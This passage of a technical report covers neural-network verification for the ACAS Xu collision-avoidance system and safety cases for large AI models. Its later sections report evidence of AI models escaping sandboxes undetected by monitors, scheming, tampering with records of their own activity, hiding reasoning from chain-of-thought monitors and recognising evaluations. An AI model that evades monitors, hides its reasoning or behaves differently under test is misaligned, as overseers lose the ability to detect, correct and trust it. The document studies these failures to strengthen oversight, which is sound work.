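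Mistakes from training are much harder to analyse this way, because nobody gave any neuron a particular job. Julian and colleagues gradually removed the weakest connections from the large network, retraining it as they went. Removing 40% of the connections changed the advisories only slightly, but by 60% the errors had doubled and the changed advisories were scattered across the whole range of encounters. A change to an early weight can affect every later layer, so an analyst would have no specific effect to enter in the FMEA table.

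Analysts can still treat the whole network as one part and list its possible wrong outputs, such as no alert, a late alert or a turn towards the intruder. They can include these events in a fault tree, but they have no service record of similar parts from which to estimate the probabilities. If they added a second network trained on the same table, they could not simply multiply the two failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail, because the networks would probably make some of the same mistakes.

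### Bounding the output of a network

Calculated bounds transfer to neural networks much better than the other tools do. Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second computes ReLU(−x), and the network outputs their sum. Katz and colleagues use a network of the same shape to explain their method. Suppose someone claims the output never exceeds 1.5.

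| Method | Reasoning | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | Each neuron is between 0 and 1 | 2 |
| Splitting into cases | If x ≥ 0, the output is x; if x ≤ 0, it is −x | 1 |
| Straight lines | ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 | 1 |

The bound of 2 is sound but too loose to prove the claim. It allows for the two neurons both being large at once, which cannot happen. Astrée's separate ranges caused false alarms in the Airbus code for a similar reason.

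Splitting gives the exact answer here, but each further neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The straight lines avoid this because they preserve the dependence on x. As x rises, one line goes up and the other goes down by the same amount. In larger networks the lines usually give looser bounds than the exact answer, so modern tools use them first and split only where necessary.

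If the claim were that the output never exceeds 0.8, the tool could return the input x = 0.9 as a counterexample. Anyone can check it by running the network once on that input.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, by letting neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing them. It splits a neuron into cases only if repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

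| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and slow | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4: never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close and straight ahead | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the right advisory in one specific region | 4 | 0 | 0 |
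| 7: no strong turns if vertical separation is large | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each check tested one property on one network. Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, and the recorded running time was about ten days. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Reluplex could not prove or disprove property 7, the only one that covered its network's whole input range.

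### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition now runs verification tools on the same networks and properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, including the one for property 7. Each tool proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. The competition has more checks than the 2017 work because it applies properties 2, 3 and 4 to all 45 networks. The limit was 116 seconds per check, so the whole set took at most six hours. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used the same checks and time limit.

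One of the three tools, Vibecheck, was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But size is only part of the difficulty. The organisers chose a set of 60 checks of image classifiers to include hard cases, and the best tool settled 38 of them.

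The competition resembles the trials with independent teams, but its result on ACAS Xu was far more repeatable than a hazard list or a severity score. The three tools used the same files and reached the same totals. However, the tools are not fully independent, because several build on the same published methods. Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

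A reviewer can check a reported violation by running the network on the input in question, but usually has to trust the tool when it reports that a property is proved. CompCert's developers supplied a proof that a small separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues describe independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal for network verifiers.

### How rounding can break a proved property

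Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after each operation. If a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. A proof that the exact total is above 100 would be correct, but the machine could still output 100.

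Real computers keep many more digits, so each error is far smaller, but errors can build up over the thousands of additions a network does. Rounding matters for ACAS Xu when two advisories have almost equal scores, because a tiny error can change which one is chosen. Different hardware may add the numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding error. A safer proof would show that the margin between the right advisory's score and the others is larger than the largest possible rounding error on the actual computer.

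The verifier may also introduce rounding errors. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample even if it only came within a small tolerance of violating a property. One tool could therefore prove that a property held while another reported a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers recalculated every counterexample with a fixed version of the software that runs the network. A counterexample whose output came within 0.0001 of a violation still earned full points, but only an exact violation could count against a tool that had proved the property. According to Ladner and colleagues, this makes the results reproducible, but borderline cases may still give different results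 on another system.

### Proved properties and real collisions

Property 3 guarantees that the system will order a turn, but not that the turn will prevent a collision. That depends on how the aircraft move and what the networks advise over the following seconds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the whole sequence of advice and motion. It assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, so any failure would come from the system itself.

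The analysis started from every possible near-collision, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude within 500 feet of each other, and worked backwards one second at a time. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounded the positions, speeds and angles before giving them to the networks. If a path led back to two aircraft still out of range of each other, the analysis replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

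The method usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one example, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. Checking the individual properties was therefore no substitute for the intent check described earlier. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the original table, so their result does not show whether training introduced the danger.

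In random simulations under the same assumptions, 1.5 million encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most sets of 1.5 million would have contained no near-collisions. In that second situation, the backward search found a near-collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second. The fastest drone in any near-collision from 150 million random simulations was flying at 343 feet per second.

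Bak and Tran proved that a restricted version was safe. If the drone flew at 1,000 feet per second or more and the system rounded its inputs, none of 3.7 million cases led to a near-collision. The proof took 32 minutes. Rounding the inputs makes the network behave like a large lookup table again, which is much easier to check. Changing the design made verification practical, as it did at Darlington and Airbus.

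### Why cameras are harder

ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can specify a condition such as "an intruder within 1,800 feet". A car's camera delivers millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations show a pedestrian. A person may be in a wheelchair, half hidden by a van, or carrying a large box. Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules can only partially describe such a category and that people also need examples to define it.

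The training images are not an adequate specification, because they do not define how the network should respond to inputs that nobody has collected. The National Academies report says that developers have to assume the network will respond sensibly to inputs that lie between its examples. In one case it describes, a network for telling bears from dogs had learned to treat snow in the background as important evidence of a bear.

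Verifiers can prove some properties of image networks, typically that the classification stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. But if the network misclassifies a pedestrian as a post, the proof shows only that it will do the same for nearly identical images. It does not cover images of a different pedestrian, or of the same one in the rain.

Even this limited property often fails. One image classifier in the 2026 competition was right on 57.2% of its test images but both right and provably stable on only 35.5%.

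The National Academies conclude that "verification is forced to rely on testing", because formal methods cover only narrow kinds of change and do not scale to large networks. The competition included a network with 138 million parameters, which weakens the point about scale, although some of the checks on that network changed only a single pixel. The lack of a specification is the more lasting problem, because even a faster verifier must be given a property to prove.

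The National Academies describe tests meant to cover the conditions in which the system will operate, estimate error rates, and look for false clues like the snow. If the system misses none of 3,000 randomly sampled and correctly labelled pedestrian images, the rule of three supports a miss rate of at most one in 1,000.

Designers can add a monitor that makes the car slow down in unfamiliar conditions. But if the monitor also relies on a trained network, it will make mistakes too. Mohseni and colleagues add that a network's confidence score does not reliably show when the network is wrong.

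### What the rules accept instead

Regulators and standards bodies have started to define other evidence for trained components. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls its approach "learning assurance". In a 2024 concept paper, it asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. It also asks them to keep test data separate from training data, estimate how well the results will carry over to new inputs, show that the network is stable under small changes, and verify the network again in the form that will run on the aircraft. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones.

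The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It concentrates on networks that stop learning before they enter service. Developers set requirements for both the data and the network, and trace them to the needs of the aircraft. Existing standards such as DO-178C still apply to the ordinary software that runs the network.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024 as a supplement to ISO 26262. It calls for a safety argument based on data set quality, test results, an analysis of what could cause wrong outputs, and monitoring after the car is on the road.

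All three approaches replace part of the missing evidence about the design with evidence about the data and the development process. A second reviewer can check some of this evidence, for instance by counting the training images that show pedestrians at night. Deciding whether the list of conditions is complete takes judgement, as it did for the hospital teams' lists of failures. Completeness is easier to judge for ACAS Xu, because its training data came from a table that spans the system's whole operating range.

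Formal proofs can also help where the inputs have a clear physical meaning. The aerospace company Collins supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from its sensor readings. The properties to be checked require, for example, that the estimate stay within a given range when the readings stay within theirs. Seven tools settled all 62 checks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Engineers would still have to decide whether each counterexample shows a dangerous estimate or a badly chosen property.

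## Safety cases for large AI models

Each ACAS Xu network had five inputs, one task and a table of good answers. A large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, accepts any text and may draft a letter, suggest a diagnosis or operate a computer for hours. Engineers can't work out its hazards from its function, because users choose the function after the developer has finished the model. No specification gives the right response to every request, either. Developers have nevertheless adopted the safety case, the document in which a reactor's operator argues that the plant is safe enough to run.

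### Why developers borrowed it

Two papers from 2024 did much to bring safety cases into AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced the safety case as a method that six British industries already used to present evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues pointed to its use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. The format probably also appealed because AI had no equivalent of DO-178C. Without such a standard to meet, a developer could still state a claim and argue for it.

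Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe how quickly the idea of safety cases for AI spread in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, began a research programme on them in 2024. Its researchers also helped to write templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot assist cyberattacks.

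Feakins and his co-authors, who work at the University of York, reduce the justification to a short inference: safety-critical industries use safety cases, their techniques can transfer to AI, so AI developers should use safety cases too. The conclusion no longer follows if developers adopt the term without the techniques.

Some of these techniques are hard to apply to AI models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Evaluators also often lack agreed right answers, so they argue that a model is no worse than an existing system or a human expert, although nobody formally certified that baseline. A supplier may also change its model without notifying a company that has built a product on it, leaving the company with a safety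 case for a model it no longer uses.

### What developers publish

Developers publish policies, test results and "system cards", which describe a model's risks and the measures against them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It was still working on a framework to set out these practices.

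OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and measures against misuse after public release. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

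Legal requirements also influence what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to models released to the public, and in some cases to models used only inside the company, if the risk is that they might get around human oversight.

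### Sorting the evidence for one model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, covers a single model and begins by arguing that it is dangerous. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as having reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, a model at this threshold can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

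The table sorts the main types of evidence that such a report needs, and adds the two containment measures from November.

| Evidence | Kind | What an outsider would need to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws | Behavioural | The model with its misuse safeguards off, the same tools and the same targets |
| Attempts to misuse the model despite its safeguards | Behavioural | The protected model, and permission to attack it |
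| Design of the safeguards | Structural | Code, settings and the rules on who gets access |
| Tests of alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend) and of monitoring | Behavioural | The model, the monitor and complete records of the runs |
| No live internet access during training | Structural | The network's configuration, probably on site |
| A halt within 35 seconds | Both | The design of the system, or a trial halt during a run |

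Behavioural evidence is quite good at showing that a model can do something. If Astra writes one working attack on a well-protected program, a second team can run that attack on the same program without access to Astra.

Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can. If it fails in 300 independent attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on its success rate, which would still allow 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. Attackers also choose their requests and may have better tools than the testers, so the test attempts are not a random sample of real use. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template used to argue inability because it supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, leaving out the argument that should connect them. That argument would have to explain why the testers'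 failure means that a determined attacker would fail too.

The structural evidence in the table mostly concerns the equipment around the model. An engineer can confirm from the configuration that a training computer has no route to the internet, much as they can check a relief valve on a drawing. None of the items explains how the model reaches a decision. The halt time bounds how long the output continues, but not how much harm the model can do in those 35 seconds.

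Most of these checks need the company's cooperation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside organisations that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workplace on the company's premises and rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Unless the publication rules let the assessors release the kind of detail in NASA's report on Toyota, their work will be less useful to later reviewers than that report was.

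### Evidence from the whole of development

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases start too late. They say developers present a model as safe because they could not find problems with it at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made specific decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, not just because test aircraft stay in the air.

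They propose that developers record and justify their choices at every stage, including what data to train on, whether to build a model whose reasoning is harder to read, and how to monitor it until it is retired. The top claim in their sample argument is that a model does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each danger, they call for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

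For weapons, the reasoning follows the usual order in safety engineering. Developers first try to eliminate the hazard by removing dangerous material from the training data. They can't find all of it, so they also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is imperfect, so they add more safeguards. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Some of this evidence is structural, since a reviewer with access to the training data could search it for instructions on growing a pathogen. The evidence on deception is weaker. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of other goals, from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large improvement, but the evidence for it comes from watching the model in tests, and 1% would be a very high failure rate in any industry described so far.

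A critic could object that a careful process does not make a safe product. McDermid found little evidence that the stricter processes in conventional software standards lead to fewer failures, and the link is probably even weaker for a model whose abilities emerge in training. The best answer is that a reviewer can trace the effects of some decisions, such as removing a document from the training data. A good safety culture is much harder to link to the model's behavior, although Feakins and colleagues argue that it matters more as models become more capable.

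Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues answer that this describes "paper safety", in which people write a document merely to approve a decision already made, and that developers making a proper case gather evidence of risk throughout development. Both sides want the evidence, so they disagree less than it first appears. But Greenblatt's concern remains reasonable, because a company that has to argue for safety still has a motive to leave out whatever weakens its argument.

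OpenAI's September guidelines address part of the criticism because they apply to training as well as release. Feakins and colleagues would probably still object if each stage had a separate case. A choice early in training can affect every later safeguard, and separate documents may hide the connection.

### Guards around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can currently understand a trained model well enough to assure its safety, however well its developers document their work. They would therefore make the safety argument depend on the model as little as possible, by having simpler systems, called guards, check what the model does. A guard that uses AI would have its own simpler guard, and the last guard would be conventional software that engineers can verify.

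Suppose a model pays a company's invoices. A short program could block any payment above $1,000, any payment to an account not on an approved list, and any payment that takes the day's total above $10,000. Engineers could write these rules as a table and prove that the code follows them. If the model has no other route to the bank, it cannot pay out more than $10,000 a day, and a reviewer can confirm this without knowing anything about the model. But the program would still allow a $900 payment on a false invoice from an approved supplier.

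Few tasks given to a general-purpose model have limits this simple. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text, where the guard cannot distinguish a user improving their English from one disguising plagiarism. To enforce a broad rule such as "avoid harm", a guard needs to understand the situation about as well as the model does, so it is probably another AI system that nobody can fully assure. They concede that such guards give only weak assurance, a level they associate with failure rates of about one in a thousand. For risks to human existence they suggest one in a trillion, though they describe all such figures as speculative.

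They argue that guards outside the model are better than guardrails inside it, which rely on the same interpretation of the situation as the model, so one mistake can make both fail. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) similarly wants separate AI systems to produce the guardrails and the code they guard, just as developers should not be the only people to test their own work.

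The benefit of a guard depends on how independent it is of the model. If a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 100, and a guard misses one harmful action in 1,000, harm gets through once in 100,000 tasks when the two fail independently. If the guard shares a flaw with the model that makes it miss a tenth of the harmful actions, harm gets through about once in 1,000 tasks, a hundred times as often. The pair of angle-of-attack sensors also lacked independence.

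Developers might hope to avoid the need for guards by correcting every failure they see. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from Koopman to show why this may not work:

| | Few common faults | Many rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each causes a failure | Once in 100 million uses | Once in 100 billion uses |
| Overall failure rate | Once in a million uses | Once in a million uses |
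| Share of faults seen after a billion uses | Nearly all | About 1% |

Correcting the observed faults makes the system almost perfect in the first case but leaves 99% of the risk in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general-purpose models to resemble the second case, so minor failures may become rarer while serious ones hardly decline.

Guards can do more when the model's answer is checkable. The model could supply a formal proof with its answer, and a conventional program could check the reasoning. CompCert's register checker works in much the same way. For questions about the world, somebody also has to check the premises, because a valid proof from a false premise doesn't show that the answer is true.

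Recent tests show that a capable model can evade a monitor. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes experiments in which AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

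This is a serious problem for a guard that has to recognise bad behaviour, but less so for one that makes it impossible. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a stronger sandbox helped even though the monitor was no better. One of the engineers in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* recommends the same approach, which is to "box it in and prove it".

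### Assuring the model itself

Many AI researchers would prefer evidence that the model itself will behave well, rather than rely on containment alone. Containment strict enough to prevent all harm might also prevent a model from being useful for work such as giving medical advice or running a laboratory.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving mathematically that an AI system is safe. This requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that can prove the system meets the specification. Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu had all three for a simplified world of two aircraft, but nobody has a comparable model of what a person will do after reading a chatbot's advice.

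Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative, and Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose networks. Its supporters can answer that a proof is useful even if it covers only one task. When an AI writes a program, people can demand a proof about that program and ignore how the AI wrote it. The AI-written compiler proof showed that this already works. But such a proof provides assurance about the program, not the model, so in practice the proof checker is a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

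The other hope is interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal signals how it produces its answers. This would be the closest equivalent of the Darlington inspection. Feakins and colleagues cite a suggestion by Sharkey and colleagues that even a qualitative understanding of a model's internal workings could inform a safety case. Lee and colleagues are more pessimistic. They list "mechanistic" evidence among the kinds a safety case can use, but write that large networks are "not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms".

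Probes are a common interpretability tool. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers, record the network's internal signals for each, and fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. They then apply the formula to new answers. A second team with the same weights, formula and inputs should get the same score, but the evidence that a high score means deception comes from the examples. Like test coverage, a probe combines structural and behavioural evidence.

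Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose it detects 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, it would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If the probe flags nothing, the model may still be deceptive in a way the examples did not include.

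Interpretability can be useful even if it only allows partial inspection of a model. If a model's answers look honest but its internal signals point to deception, that is a good reason to delay its release. For now, interpretability is therefore better suited to challenging a safety case than to providing the main evidence for one. It also requires access to the model's weights, which companies guard closely. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, specialises in interpretability.

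### Reading the model's reasoning

A simpler form of inspection is to read what the model writes while it works. Many models write out a "chain of thought", in which they work through a problem before giving a final answer. If an agent plans to delete a log file to hide a mistake, the plan may appear there in ordinary language. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, and that the agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

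But a chain of thought is another output of the model, so it is behavioural evidence about one run, and it is not guaranteed to describe the calculation that produced the answer. It covers at most the task the model has just done, whereas a Darlington table covered every input to a subprogram.

The method is also becoming less dependable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews in May 2026 to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

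One reason is that models need to write out less of their working. AISI gave them mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model only managed problems estimated to take about six minutes. A model might therefore leave no written trace of a harmful plan that would take a person half an hour to work out.

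Models can also control what they write. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models hide things unprompted. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

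Models may also recognise a test. In one trial before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results do not represent its behaviour in service, however many tests it passes. Ladkin's software with the maintenance mode had a similar problem, but with a model the test itself could trigger the change in behaviour.

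AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning should therefore specify how difficult a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and should include a new measurement for each new model.
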